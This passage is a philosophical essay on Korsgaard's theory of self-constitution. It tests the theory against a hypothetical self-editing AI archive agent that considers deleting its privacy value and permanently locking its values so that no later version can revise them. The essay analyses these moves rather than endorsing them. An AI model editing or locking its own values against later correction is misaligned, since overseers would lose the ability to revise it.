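However, naming an incentive doesn't explain why the agent sides with it. If the agent says it chose entry 12 because that entry protects living people, the same reason would favour any other entry that protected them equally well, so the agent has a principle after all. If it has no reason, it has picked entry 12 as a shopper picks one of two identical tins from a shelf. Korsgaard could say that even the shopper has a principle, which is that either tin will do. She couldn't say this about the mother, who doesn't think that either choice will do.

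So Korsgaard has a good case that anyone who chooses for a reason commits herself to treating it as a reason in similar cases. As Garnett points out, willing universally in this minimal sense is the same as acting on what one takes to be reasons. But Korsgaard's argument was supposed to show that acting requires reasons of this kind, and the mother's refusal still looks like an action without one.

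### Where the standards come from

Suppose the archive agent decides to start valuing the work of amateur historians. If it has a reason for the change, it must already have a standard by which this counts as a reason, and the new value seems to add no authority of its own. If it has no reason, the new value is arbitrary. In *A Law of One's Own*, O'Shea poses this dilemma for anyone who thinks that all practical authority comes from laws we give ourselves, calling such lawmaking "either redundant or arbitrary".

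A value that an agent derives from an earlier one can still change what it does. An agent that cares about accurate history might discover that amateurs catch errors that professionals miss, and its new respect for them would change how it treats their requests. But the respect gets its authority from the concern for accuracy, and that concern also has a source. The agent's developers presumably supplied its first standards, much as parents do for a child. If every chain of reasons ends in a standard the agent never chose, then not all of its laws come from itself.

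To solve this, Korsgaard looks for a standard that needs no further standard to justify it. *Reassessing the Foundation* sets out her reasoning with a free agent that adopts a principle, P1, and is asked why. If the agent cites P2, the same question arises about P2, and then about P3. According to Korsgaard, the series can stop only where the demand for a further reason is "impossible, unnecessary, or incoherent". She thinks the principle of acting only on universal laws meets this test, because it requires only that a free will choose a law. An agent that asked for a reason to have any law at all would already be looking for a law to settle the matter.

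A principle that every free agent already follows can stop the regress, but *Reassessing the Foundation* objects that such a principle gives no guidance, since the wanton and the egoist follow it too. O'Shea similarly argues that even if an agent must have some practical identity to act, it can still sensibly ask which one to have, and by Korsgaard's own standard it must keep reflecting as long as it can sensibly ask. Korsgaard could reply that the moral law rules out some identities and leaves the rest to the agent. O'Shea thinks this would leave too much of life to whatever the agent happens to prefer. The reply also depends on the further argument for the moral law.

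Garnett's charge of circularity is more damaging to the argument against particularistic willing. Garnett objects that Korsgaard can't appeal to constitutive principles while she is still trying to prove that acting requires principles. Without that appeal, she has given no reason to think a principle is a safer place to stop than a desire.

She could try to supply one by challenging doubters to describe a decision made without any principle. But when people stop reflecting because they have to act, as Garnett thinks most do, they act on whatever they still identify with and haven't yet questioned. That could equally be a principle or a desire. An archive agent with a deadline could do the same, and with more time it might question whatever it would have acted on.

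O'Shea prefers to give up the idea that we make the law ourselves. He revives a view he finds in Christian Wolff, an eighteenth-century German philosopher, who thought that reasonable people come to know a law of nature and make it their own by understanding why it holds. Cohen similarly describes reason as sovereign over us and as the source of the law's stability. This would answer Hobbes, because an agent can't repeal a law it didn't make, even if it deletes its belief in that law. Korsgaard can't accept this answer because she holds that nothing is a law for an agent until the agent makes it one. She also complains that when someone asks why such a law has authority, realists simply insist that it does, and O'Shea only sketches how they might reply.

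## Could an agent unify itself around any values at all?

If nothing is a law for an agent until the agent makes it one, a lot depends on which laws it can make and still be one agent. According to the triviality objection, a self-editing agent can make almost any law it likes. The full argument has six steps:

1. An agent meets the standard of unity if it governs itself by a principle it identifies with, and nothing in it regularly defeats that principle.
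2. For any set of values, there is a principle that serves them.
3. A self-editing agent can remove whatever in itself conflicts with that principle.
4. So for any set of values, some series of edits would unify the agent around them.
5. If an agent can meet a standard with any values, the standard excludes none.
6. So the standard of unity places no limit on what a self-editing agent may come to value.

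Most of the dispute is about step 1, because Korsgaard means more by unity than this step allows. But the later steps also have weaknesses.

Step 2 is slightly too strong. If the archive agent wants both to publish every letter and to publish none, no principle can fully serve both values, though the agent could rank them. Such conflicts rule out only certain combinations of values, and a unified agent could hold either of these values without the other.

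Step 3 assumes that an agent has full control over itself, which existing systems lack. Tallam's agent, for instance, kept much of an edited trait after Tallam restored the original description. Even an agent with full control would need some principle to direct its edits, so it couldn't unify itself around having no principle.

According to step 4, a suitable series of edits exists, but it doesn't follow that the agent could make them as its own act. An archive agent that cares about its donors may find no reason to become cruel to them. But another agent might have been cruel from the start and need no edits. Unity may therefore restrict how an agent can change its values, while still allowing any set of values.

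The last two steps overlook that a standard can exclude combinations. Almost any belief belongs to some consistent set, but consistency still rules out some combinations. Someone who believes that the archive opens at nine, and also that its only door stays locked until ten, has to give up a belief. In the same way, unity could require the archive agent to settle its conflict over the letters without determining how. The conclusion should therefore be that unity doesn't by itself exclude any particular value. That is still a problem for Korsgaard, who wants to show that a cruel agent has a reason to change even if its cruelty fits everything else about it.

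### What the form of a law rules out

Some principles fail because of their form. If Korsgaard's argument against particularistic willing works, an agent can't live by a series of choices that commit it to nothing. A principle can also defeat itself. Korsgaard notes in *Mill, Kant, Griffiths, and Williams on Raskolnikov's Crime* that philosophers disagree about how bad principles are supposed to contradict themselves when universalized. On the practical contradiction interpretation, a principle tells us to do an act to achieve an end, and it fails if the act would no longer achieve that end once everyone followed the principle.

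Suppose the archive agent falsely promises confidentiality to get families to hand over their letters. If every archive did this, no family would believe the promise, so the principle fails the test. But an archive could promise nothing and publish whatever it received, and that principle would pass. The test therefore rules out lying to get letters, but not the agent's indifference to privacy.

Kant has a second test, which Pauer-Studer describes as a contradiction in willing. A principle fails it if we can imagine a world in which everyone follows the principle but couldn't rationally want to live in that world. A person who never helps anyone may fail this test because she will need help herself. A self-editing agent could try to pass by deleting any end that it might need help with. Deleting every such end would be hard, since the agent might need help with almost any of its ends, but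 it could at least stop minding most of the things that make human beings dislike a world without kindness.

Both tests also assume that the law covers everyone. The categorical imperative in Korsgaard's narrow sense does not settle whom the law covers, so an agent's law might cover only its own conduct. The false promise would then fail only if the agent's own repeated lying made donors stop believing the agent.

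### Having a constitution and having a good one

Korsgaard has her own reason for saying that some principles unify an agent better than others. She treats a bad action as a defective one, like a house with a leaking roof, which requires that agents can meet the standards of action to different degrees. But her argument against particularistic willing seems to allow no degrees, because it holds that someone either identifies with a principle of choice or is a heap of impulses.

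According to Garnett, Korsgaard deals with this by changing the subject from whether an agent has a constitution to how good its constitution is. Any constitution gives an agent procedural unity, because it lets one part speak for the whole. Substantive unity is the further integration that only good constitutions are supposed to provide. Korsgaard writes that because constitutions aim to unify the soul, defective ones "must lead to disunity and to that extent must undercut agency".

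Garnett thinks Korsgaard still has to prove that principles differ in how well they unify an agent, with the moral law doing it best, and that acting requires this kind of unity. Her argument against particularistic willing can't establish either claim, because it is only about whether an agent needs some principle at all.

Garnett argues that a thing can be unified in one way and divided in another. This is a reply to the seemingly obvious claim that an agent must be unified, just as a house must be more than a pile of bricks. A terrorist organisation may share a single ideology while its members live in separate cells across several countries. Frank Gehry designed his house in Santa Monica so that its parts would clash, but it would be silly to call it defective for lacking unity. Republican constitutions deliberately divide power between institutions, and this doesn't make them bad.

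Substantive unity might be an external standard for agents. Unified agents may be better than divided ones in the way that clever agents are better than stupid ones, without being agents to any greater degree. Step 1 of the triviality objection needs only procedural unity. To reject that step, Korsgaard has to say what else unity involves. She can't just define unity as obedience to the moral law, because then a cruel agent could reasonably ask why it should want to be unified.

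### Jeremy's evening

In the chapter of *Self-constitution* on defective action, Korsgaard borrows a ranking of souls from Plato's *Republic*, from the just soul, which Plato calls aristocratic, down to the tyrannical one. The last column of the table describes what an archive agent of each kind might do with the box of letters.

| Soul | What governs it | What it might do with the letters |
|---|---|---|
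| Aristocratic | Justice | Look for terms that the donors and the historians could both accept |
| Timocratic | Honour | Do whatever would earn an archive the most respect |
| Oligarchic | Prudence | Choose whichever course better protects its funding |
| Democratic | Whatever it most wants at the moment | Publish a few, then start on something else |
| Tyrannical | A single obsession | Publish them all, whatever happens to anyone |

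Korsgaard's example of a democratic soul is Jeremy, a college student who sits down one evening to study for an exam. He feels too restless to concentrate, so he goes for a walk. A book in a shop window draws him inside, but before he finds it he meets his friend Neil, who invites him to the bar next door. The noise there gives him a headache, and he goes home before his beer arrives. By then his head hurts too much to study.

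Korsgaard says that each of Jeremy's impulses undercuts the one before, which leaves him "almost completely incapable of effective action". Garnett points out that Jeremy never breaks the rule of taking the means to his ends, though he seems to, because he gives up each end before he neglects it. His one settled commitment is to do whatever he most wants, and he keeps it all evening.

Jeremy lacks lasting commitments to anything more specific, such as passing the exam. But this can't be what makes a soul disunified, because the tyrant has such a commitment and Korsgaard ranks him below Jeremy. Garnett also changes the story so that the book is a rare edition Jeremy has long wanted to give his father, and Neil is someone Jeremy hopes to win over. Each of Jeremy's decisions now serves a project he has thought about, but the evening still ends in failure, through bad luck that a just person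 could also have.

If Jeremy could edit himself, he could delete his restlessness and carry on studying, as long as deleting it was what he most wanted. He could go on to remove every inclination likely to interrupt another. He would then get a lot done without giving up his democratic principle. Korsgaard could object that his life would stay unified only as long as his desires happened to be compatible. But Jeremy would have made them compatible, and he could check them every morning, though he would have no reason to check on a morning when he didn't feel like it. He could fix that too, by making the wish for an orderly life permanently his strongest, but then he would resemble Plato's oligarch.

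### What is wrong with the tyrant?

The tyrant pursues one thing, such as power, and lets nothing distract him. He looks more unified than Jeremy, and perhaps more than the just person, who has to consider many claims.

One possible answer is that the tyrant rules the rest of himself by force. A man obsessed with power may still get lonely, or feel sorry for someone he has ruined, and he has to stifle these feelings because his obsession leaves no room for them. Many human tyrants are probably like this. But a self-editing tyrant could delete the loneliness and the pity, and would then have nothing to stifle.

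Korsgaard's Constitutional Model suggests instead that one desire has taken over reason's job in the tyrant, like a general who has seized the government. The just person reconsiders her commitments when circumstances change, but an archive agent obsessed with publishing the letters would not, even if it learned that publication would get someone killed. This difference would remain even if the tyrant deleted all his other desires.

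It is less clear that the difference is one of unity. The just person is also inflexible about doing what is just. If her stubbornness about justice doesn't divide her, Korsgaard needs to explain why stubbornness about power divides the tyrant. We might say that he ignores good reasons and she doesn't. That is a serious fault, but in saying so we assume that there are reasons he ought to care about, which is what Korsgaard hoped to prove.

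She also says that people with other constitutions lose their unity in some circumstances, whereas the just person can follow her principles whatever happens. An agent that lives only to publish one box of letters will have nothing to do if the letters burn. But Garnett replies that these people have universal principles too. Whatever happens, the timocrat can try to do what is honourable and the oligarch what is prudent. They may fail, but the just person doesn't always bring about justice either. A self-editing tyrant could also choose an obsession it can never complete, such as calculating digits of π.

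Korsgaard also argues that an agent can stay unified over time only if it treats its reasons as public. Without that argument, the ranking of souls gives a tyrant who edits his own values little reason to think he is failing as an agent.

### Evil people who know what they are doing

Several philosophers have used examples of evil people to press this objection. In a 2013 paper on whether Korsgaard can explain evil action, Raymond Critch distinguishes being indifferent to suffering from believing that one ought to be indifferent to it. Few people could make indifference a universal rule for themselves, because they would have to suppress most of their ordinary responses to pain. Adopting the belief is much easier. Someone who winces at another person's pain can decide that wincing is an unfortunate result of evolution and that he ought to get over it. If he could edit himself, he could then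 delete the wince, and the rule of indifference would become as easy to follow as the belief is to adopt.

Rose-Barry (2017), in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls*, argues that Korsgaard can't adequately account for evil actions or evil people, and so fails by her own standards, since she aims to give a comprehensive account of action. He concludes that if self-constitution is the key to agency, we have to abandon the Platonic and Kantian parts of her theory. Agents would still make themselves into agents, but might do so in the service of evil. A defender of the triviality objection could accept all of this.

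In an earlier paper, Korsgaard says that rational agents always take their ends to be objectively good. On this view, people do wrong only by mistake. Barbara Herman, another Kantian, holds that anyone who acts from the motive of duty does the right thing, and that this is no accident. *Non-accidental rightness and the guise of the objectively good* argues that the two claims together make moral evil impossible, and suggests rejecting both. If Korsgaard is right, an agent that deleted its pity would have to think it was justified in doing so, and could not be knowingly making itself worse.

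Pauer-Studer objects that evil often takes careful thought. People who plan atrocities may reflect on their aims, choose effective means and control their impulses, so they seem to be well-constituted agents by Korsgaard's own description. Korsgaard replies that such people have adopted the wrong law, as Plato's defective souls do. Pauer-Studer thinks Korsgaard can't say this while also holding that a free will is necessarily a moral will, since such a will couldn't choose the wrong law.

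Korsgaard can avoid the contradiction with her distinction between the categorical imperative and the moral law. A tyrant can obey the categorical imperative, because he has a law, but still break the moral law, because his law ignores everyone else. But then being an agent commits him only to the categorical imperative, unless she can prove the further steps from it to the moral law.

Pauer-Studer's own solution distinguishes two kinds of rule. Regulative rules tell participants in a practice what to do, and constitutive rules make it the practice it is. If a chess player once moves a pawn sideways, her opponent corrects her and the game continues. If she keeps doing it, her opponent will eventually conclude she has stopped playing chess. Pauer-Studer thinks morality is also a practice. Its constitutive rule is Kant's requirement to act on laws that could govern a community of people who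 respect one another, which Kant calls a realm of ends. Someone who tells a convenient lie breaks a regulative rule but remains a moral agent. Someone who rejects the whole practice may lose her moral identity, but she is still an agent.

This account explains evil much more simply than Korsgaard's does, but it gives up the claim that every agent is already committed to morality. Pauer-Studer accepts this. She thinks philosophers can only offer good reasons for joining the practice of morality, and the main one is that other people's actions affect us. Without shared rules and mutual respect, each of us would be at the mercy of what others happened to want.

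Her reason is a good one for human beings, who can't stop being vulnerable. A self-editing agent might be able to stop caring how others treat it. The agent and others might still owe each other respect, but the agent would no longer feel the pressure that leads people to accept the bargain.

Korsgaard no longer relies only on the argument from freedom to morality. In 2024, she wrote that Kant was closer to the truth when he argued from morality to freedom, though she thinks a full account needs parts of both. The argument from morality helps someone who already recognises that she has moral obligations, but it is harder to see how it could persuade an agent that had deleted every trace of that recognition.

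### The ideal Mafioso

G. A. Cohen's example of a bad person with principles is an idealized Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. When he is tempted to spare someone the code requires him to kill, he steps back from the temptation, reflects, and does what he thinks a man in his position must do. Cohen says that the Mafioso can rise above his impulses as much as anyone can. The Mafioso therefore seems to meet Korsgaard's conditions for giving himself a law, even though the law is terrible.

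As Pauer-Studer reports, Korsgaard agrees that the Mafioso's obligations are real, but she thinks he would give them up if he reflected further. He cares about being a strong and honourable man, and that role, like all his others, gets its authority from his humanity, meaning his capacity to value things and set ends for himself. Once he sees this, he will have to value humanity, which he can't do while living by the code. Whether he gets that far "depends on how much of the light of reflection is on".

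Pauer-Studer objects that the authority of moral principles shouldn't depend on how much a Mafioso reflects. Korsgaard could reply that their authority depends on what he would conclude if he reflected fully, whether or not he does. This reply helps, but it depends entirely on the argument that full reflection leads to valuing humanity.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) sets out this argument. We give an end value by choosing it, so its value depends on our capacity to choose. We must therefore value that capacity in ourselves and in others. Critics reply that something can be necessary for a thing's value without being valuable itself. A patient's medicine is valuable to her only because she is ill, but she doesn't have to value her illness. The step from valuing the capacity to choose in oneself to valuing it in everyone also needs a separate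 defence.

A self-editing Mafioso could protect his code of honor in two ways. He could delete his ability to question it, which would be a bad edit by Korsgaard's standards. Or he could keep questioning everything and delete only his sympathy for the people he hurts. If Korsgaard's argument is sound, the second edit wouldn't protect his code, because he would still value things and so would still be committed to valuing humanity. If it isn't sound, he could reflect fully on his code and see nothing wrong with it.

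### Caligula makes no mistake

Sharon Street accepts something close to the conclusion of the triviality objection, even for human beings. She and Korsgaard are both constructivists, who hold that normative truths depend on the point of view of agents who value things. Korsgaard thinks that every such point of view includes a commitment to humanity. Street's view, Humean constructivism, is that an agent's reasons depend on the values she happens to start with. Her example is an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make people suffer as much as possible. According to Street, he has reason to torture people for fun and makes no mistake in doing so.

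On this view, an agent can still make mistakes, as Caligula would if he spent his time on tortures that didn't hurt. Street thinks we needn't be alarmed that our moral commitments depend on where we started, and she compares them to love. A mother knows she might never have had this child, but this doesn't weaken her love's hold on her. Michael Bratman replies that love's power to drive us is different from its authority over us. The comparison is also weaker for a self-editing agent, which might be able to delete a love that had become inconvenient.

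Street has also defended a character invented by Parfit, a hedonist who cares about his pain in the ordinary way except that he does not care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses a version in which his preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he bitterly regrets having scheduled an agonising operation for that day. His earlier and later selves are then in conflict, because the earlier ones arrange for the Tuesday one to suffer. If he could edit himself, he could end the conflict by making sure that he never minded pain on Tuesdays, though he would still be as eccentric as before.

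Some philosophers who share Street's Humean starting point still think Caligula goes wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Lenman thinks people rule out torture for fun by deliberating together in a community that lasts over time, so Caligula represents a political collapse rather than a failure of reflection. Dale Dorsey thinks the immoralist is socially dysfunctional and undermines our shared understanding of ourselves as productive members of a society. These answers seem right about human beings, who depend on each other and mostly want to belong, but an agent that could edit out its need for company would have less reason to be troubled by either.

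Street herself later tried to show that ethics could be objective if every agent faced the same problem and morality was the best or only solution to it. The problem she considers is that anyone attached to things will lose them. Her solution, which draws on Buddhism, is to identify with a point of view that isn't vulnerable to loss, and she thinks this leads to an ethics of compassion. A self-editing agent could solve the problem more easily, by deleting its attachment to whatever it lost and forming a new one.

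Street's original view describes such agents well, but it can't settle whether an agent should have kept a value it deleted. Suppose the archive agent deletes its concern for privacy. Its earlier values may imply that it should have kept that concern, while its current values imply that the concern wasn't worth keeping. Street can report both verdicts, but she has no further standpoint from which to choose between them. Korsgaard wanted the standard of unity to provide that standpoint.

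### Deleting the losing side

Option (a) for the archive agent was to delete its privacy value. By Korsgaard's test for actions, the deletion would count as the agent's own act if the agent decided on it using its principle of choice, but as the product of only one part of the agent if the wish to publish bypassed that principle.

An act of government can still be a bad one. A city that exiles a minority by a proper vote keeps its procedural unity. It may also gain substantive unity, since everyone who remains agrees, but it does so by expelling the minority instead of finding terms that all its citizens could live under.

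Whether the agent made the edit is a separate question from whether it is unified now, so the difference between government and faction still matters even when nothing in the agent is left to object. If the wish to publish took control at noon, the agent's contentment a minute later doesn't change what happened, just as a coup is still a coup after the rebels have shot the old government. The agent may nevertheless be unified afterwards, and able to publish the letters the next day wholeheartedly and on principle.

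Korsgaard says that an action is good or bad depending on how well it constitutes the agent. This is awkward for her because an edit that wasn't a proper action may leave behind an agent that constitutes itself very well. She could reply that unity is something an agent does, so removing a conflict isn't the same as governing it. But an agent with no conflicts still has to decide what to do, and if it does so by a principle it identifies with, it seems to be governing itself.

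How much the agent loses by the deletion depends partly on what a desire is. Pendlebury (2025) discusses critics who object that Korsgaard's image of stepping back from desires makes them seem like alien impulses, unfit to be even provisional reasons, though many of these critics doubt that she means this. If the privacy value were only an impulse, deleting it would just remove an irritation. But if it was the agent's way of recognising that the donors might have a claim, then by deleting it without considering that claim, the agent dismissed the claim without finding out whether it was sound.

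The agent no longer has any objection to publishing the letters, but the family that donated them may object strongly. On Korsgaard's account, the family's objection matters to the agent only if other people's reasons are also reasons for the agent. Street would say that it matters only if the agent's remaining values give it some reason to care.

It also isn't obvious that the agent should have wanted to get rid of its conflict. In *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, Feldman and Hazlett argue against the common view that emotional harmony is the ideal. They define ambivalence as unresolved inconsistent desire and think it is sometimes the appropriate response. An archivist who decides to publish the letters but still wishes she could have spared the family may understand her situation better than one who feels no regret. If so, the archive agent could have followed option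 (b), ranked its values, and kept some regret.

### Did self-editing create the problem?

Garnett's tyrant, Cohen's Mafioso and Street's Caligula are all supposed to be human, or nearly so, and the arguments about them don't involve self-editing. If these characters are possible, then procedural unity is compatible with terrible values even without self-editing, which adds only a reliable way to become such a person.

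The problem was probably easier to overlook in humans because they rarely achieve that kind of unity. A cruel man usually wants to keep his friends, still feels some pity and wishes to think well of himself. His cruelty conflicts with these motives, so people naturally suppose that cruelty itself divides a person. A self-editing cruel agent could remove those motives, and nothing in Korsgaard's ranking of souls shows that it would still be divided.

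Human psychology hid the problem, but it also gave the standard of unity a good deal of practical content. People can't delete most of what they care about, so a person who wants to be unified has to find principles that accommodate it, including her attachments to other people. The standard works a little like the equation x + y = 10. If x is fixed at 7, y has to be 3, but if we can choose both, the equation hardly restricts either. A self-editing agent is in the second position because it can change its principles and its cares together.

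This suggests that the amount of guidance an agent gets from the standard depends on how much of itself it can edit. If the archive agent could rewrite everything except its concern for the donors, it would still have to find a principle compatible with that concern. Much of the guidance that Korsgaard hoped would come from the form of agency would then come from the fixed concern, and an agent with a fixed hatred of the donors would be guided in the opposite direction.

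## Does staying one agent over time require treating reasons as shared?

Korsgaard hopes to rule out cruel values without relying on anything an agent happens to care about. She argues that reasons are public, meaning that one agent's reasons also have force for others, and that an agent who treats its reasons as private can't remain one agent over time. If she is right, a tyrant who rewrites his own values fails as an agent even after he has deleted his pity and loneliness.

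She needs this argument because a universal law can give everyone the same reason without making one person's reason count for anyone else. Garnett quotes her remark that private reasons are like toothbrushes, "all pretty much alike, but we must each have our own". In her example of two people who want the same object, a gunman can grant that his rival has just as good a reason to shoot and still try to shoot first. The gunman has a universal law, but he treats his rival's reason only as a fact about what the rival is likely to do.

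If reasons were public, the two of them would have to look for terms they could both accept, such as drawing lots. Public reasons are roughly what other philosophers call agent-neutral reasons. However, Korsgaard (1993) attacks the usual distinction between agent-neutral and agent-relative values in *The Reasons We Can Share*.

### The Russian nobleman

Korsgaard connects public reasons with unity over time by discussing a young Russian socialist who arranges to give his future estates to the peasants in case he loses his ideals. Parfit (1984) tells the story in *Reasons and Persons* as a puzzle about promises. The socialist signs a document that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, and tells her to regard any husband who asks her to revoke it as his "corrupted later self". In middle age he does ask, and she may feel that agreeing would betray the young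 man she married.

Parfit says that someone who has received a promise can normally release the person who made it, whatever the promise said. He compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If the general then tells them to retreat, they should retreat. We make exceptions when something clouds a person's judgment, as when a smoker begs for the cigarettes he asked a friend to withhold, or when Odysseus, tied to the mast, hears the Sirens. But if the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly, Parfit says, his wife can regard herself as still bound only by thinking that she made her promise to an earlier self, who no longer exists to release her.

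Korsgaard is more interested in what is wrong with the young man. As Garnett explains, she thinks he treats his older self much as the gunman treats his rival. He knows the older man will have reasons to keep the land, but sees them as "facts to contend with, as tools and obstacles", and sets out to defeat them. He is therefore at war with himself, and Korsgaard concludes that he fails as an agent. To be one agent over time, he would have to give his past and future reasons some weight in what he decides now.

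This diagnosis depends on how the young man sees the change. Korsgaard says he expects his values to change but doesn't expect to become irrational. Yet in Parfit's version he calls his older self corrupted, which suggests he thinks the older man will be wrong. If he does, he isn't like the gunman, who thinks his rival's reasons are as good as his own.

Garnett argues that he could make this judgment without public reasons. Suppose socialist books have only strengthened the young man's old-fashioned belief that a nobleman should look after his serfs. His principle is that each nobleman has a reason to give his inheritance to his own serfs. The reason is private, since it gives him no stake in what happens on anyone else's estate. But it applies to him at fifty as much as at twenty, so he can judge that his older self will be wrong to keep the land.

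Korsgaard could object that this assumes the older man is the same person, when sharing reasons was supposed to make him so. The principle covers every nobleman, so it condemns the older man even if he counts as someone else. But the young man would then have no reason of his own to stop him, so private reasons would explain why he disapproves but not why he signs the document.

Garnett also points out that a supremely virtuous person might have good evidence that she will decline morally and stop responding to some important reasons. She may have a duty to limit the damage, perhaps by putting her money in someone else's hands. She would then be plotting against her later self, as the Russian did, and her commitment to public reasons doesn't prevent this and may even require it.

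Korsgaard can say that the virtuous person is preparing for an illness, whereas the Russian has no such excuse. But she then has to explain why one kind of conflict between earlier and later selves undermines agency while the other is only a misfortune. Garnett thinks she hasn't shown that treating later reasons as public is a constitutive standard of agency rather than just a good quality in an agent, like imagination.

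### From later selves to other people

Even if an agent has to share reasons with its later selves, it might not have to share them with anyone else. Walden (2018), in *Morality, Agency, and Other People*, reconstructs how Korsgaard tries to show that it must also share them with other people. She begins with a student and a teacher who are trying to arrange a meeting. If the student has a class at three, the teacher must treat that as a reason not to meet then, because if either of them fails to turn up, neither has done what they set out to do. While they deliberate together, each must respect the other as a source of reasons.

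People can avoid this obligation by avoiding joint deliberation, or by breaking it off as soon as they could gain by cheating. But Korsgaard says that even the most determined private reasoner must interact with one person in this way, namely himself. His present self can't carry out a plan that takes time unless his later self takes it up. Walden sets out the rest of the argument in four steps:

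1. Anyone who interacts with someone else has to respect that person's humanity.
2. Every agent has to interact with itself.
3. No agent can limit its interactions to certain selves, because action is what constitutes those selves.
4. So every agent has to respect everyone's humanity.

In the third step, Korsgaard considers whether someone could decide to respect only his own humanity, and replies that the question is "ill-formed". What is his own depends on what he makes of himself by acting, so "only my own" doesn't yet refer to anything when he decides. Walden compares this to intending to go two feet to the left of wherever one ends up going.

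Walden thinks the circle is harmless. He imagines homesteaders who have just started building on a prairie with no property lines. When a neighbour proposes that they build a duplex together, one of them says he would rather work on his own house. He knows well enough what he means, though the house hardly exists yet. An archive agent that rewrites its values every week could similarly distinguish its own values from those of the donors, even though it hasn't settled what its own values will be.

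Step 4 also goes too far. It resembles the old puzzle about baldness, in which the lack of an exact number of hairs separating bald people from the rest seems to show that everyone is bald or nobody is. Yet a man with a quarter of a million hairs is plainly not bald. Similarly, Walden says, the group of people an agent deliberates with may have no sharp boundary, and some people may still be definitely outside it.

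Step 1 also has a difficulty, since people often ask questions and make requests for purely strategic reasons. Korsgaard can reply that she uses "interaction" to mean real joint activity. Walden notes that Margaret Gilbert's work supports this reply, because Gilbert thinks joint activities rest on a joint commitment that gives each party rights against the other. But the stronger the sense of "interaction", the harder it is to show that we must interact with everybody.

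Conspirators share reasons selectively. David Velleman, another philosopher in the Kantian tradition, argues that a plan to deceive someone is unstable because the deceiver can't make sense of it from the victim's point of view. If the victim sees through the plan, it is pointless, so the deceiver drops it. But if the victim sees that the deceiver has dropped it, the plan might work after all, and so on without end. Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, replies that the plan makes perfect sense to an accomplice. Suppose the archive agent and a historian agree to trick the family into handing over more letters. They can treat each other's reasons as reasons and plan together for years, while treating the family's wishes as obstacles.

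In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard had tried to show more directly that reasons, like meanings, are public from the start. She modelled her argument on Ludwig Wittgenstein's claim that there could not be a language only one person could understand. Gert (2012) explains in *Korsgaard's Private-Reasons Argument* that Korsgaard's account had seemed to make all reasons relative to the agent, because it based them on the agent's practical identity and the value she places on her own humanity. Korsgaard meant the comparison with language to correct this.

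Beyleveld, in *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*, calls this appeal to Wittgenstein "misdirected and unnecessary". He defends the philosopher Alan Gewirth, whose argument for morality Korsgaard had rejected because she thought it treated reasons as private. Whether or not that defence succeeds, the comparison with language doesn't show that the gunman must share his rival's reason. He can understand the reason, and state it in words they both know, without giving it any weight.

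### Tonight's intruder and next month's second thoughts

A self-editing agent faces the nobleman's problem more often than he did, because its values can change overnight. Suppose the archive agent's rule is to put privacy first while anyone named in the letters is alive. It learns that an intruder will rewrite its values tonight and that it will then want to publish everything. It can't keep the intruder out, so it encrypts the letters and gives the only key to the family.

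The agent is working against whoever will be running the archive tomorrow, but it has much in common with Garnett's virtuous person, because it expects to be damaged rather than to change its mind. Korsgaard's test is whether an agent is the author of a change, and by that test tomorrow's agent may not be a continuation of today's. If it isn't, today's agent is defending the archive against an outsider rather than fighting itself.

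Now suppose the agent expects to change its values itself. It plans to spend a month studying what happened to families after other archives published their letters, then revise its rule based on what it learns. It suspects it will become more willing to publish. If it gives away the key tonight to stop its later self from publishing, Korsgaard's diagnosis fits the agent better than it fits the Russian, because the agent treats its later self's conclusion as an enemy's plan even though it respects how that self will reach it.

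If the agent already knew which consideration would persuade it, it ought to change its mind now. The conflict arises only because it trusts the inquiry without knowing the result. It can avoid the conflict by leaving the decision open until the month ends, which gives its later reasons some authority over what it does tonight. But it doesn't have to give the families' reasons the same authority. It might trust its own future judgment completely and study the families only to learn how much trouble they could cause.

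### Locking one's values

An agent might prefer to prevent such conflicts by editing itself so that no later version can change the privacy rule or even want to. No later version would then disagree with the rule, so the agent couldn't be in conflict with itself over it in any ordinary sense.

If the lock stops only intruders, it is no more a sign of inner conflict than a password is. If it also stops the agent from acting on its own better judgment, the agent has done what the Russian did, but more thoroughly. He had to rely on his wife, who could have listened to his arguments and decided he had a point, which a lock can't do.

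A permanent lock also stops an agent from revising its principles when a new case reveals an exception. A locked archive agent would have had to keep the second box of letters unpublished to protect the living woman mentioned in them, even though she had asked for them to be published. A temporary lock is easier to defend. Odysseus had himself tied up only while the ship passed the Sirens, and an agent that expected an intruder tonight could lock its values until morning.

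Parfit suggests that a promise can bind only the self who makes it. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that if the older Russian is a new self, he can complain that the young one signed away an inheritance that wasn't his. (Beck adds that the wife would then be a widow, no longer entitled to revoke the document.) If an agent's later versions count as other agents, they could make the same complaint about a permanent lock on its values, although the lock ensures that none of them will. If they are the same agent, it should be able to countermand its own earlier order, as Parfit's general can.

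Without shared reasons, locking in an agent's values doesn't guarantee its unity over time, because agents with identical values can still conflict. Two people who want the same object may be exactly alike in what they value, since each wants the object for himself. Suppose the archive agent permanently locks in the value of having as easy a day as possible today. Each day's version leaves the difficult boxes for the next, which inherits the backlog and does the same, so the versions work against each other despite agreeing about what matters.

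If the agent instead locks in a concern that the letters stay safe, no matter who looks after them or when, each version can carry on where the last one stopped. Korsgaard seems right that an agent's earlier and later selves must have something in common. But that can be a concern for the letters as physical objects, without any concern for the people who wrote them. A tyrant who locked in a lifelong plan for power would share a reason with all his later selves and with nobody else.

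A lock would also remove a difficulty that Anomaly finds in Korsgaard's 1989 reply to Parfit. Korsgaard imagines a series of rational agents occupying one body, each of whom needs the others' cooperation. Anomaly answers that these agents couldn't bargain as contemporaries can. The present agent has no reason to carry out an earlier agent's plans if they conflict with its own interests. It also can't help a later agent in exchange for a benefit now, because the later agent can't affect the past. With a lock, the earlier agent doesn't need a bargain, because it can decide what the later agent's interests will be.

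### A lock is not a commitment

Hinchman's account of commitment suggests a further reason to doubt that a lock gives an agent the right kind of unity. He discusses Gregory Kavka's puzzle, in which a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day that would make you ill for a day or two. The billionaire will pay in the morning and doesn't care whether you drink it. Forming the intention seems impossible, because you know that by noon you will have no reason to drink.

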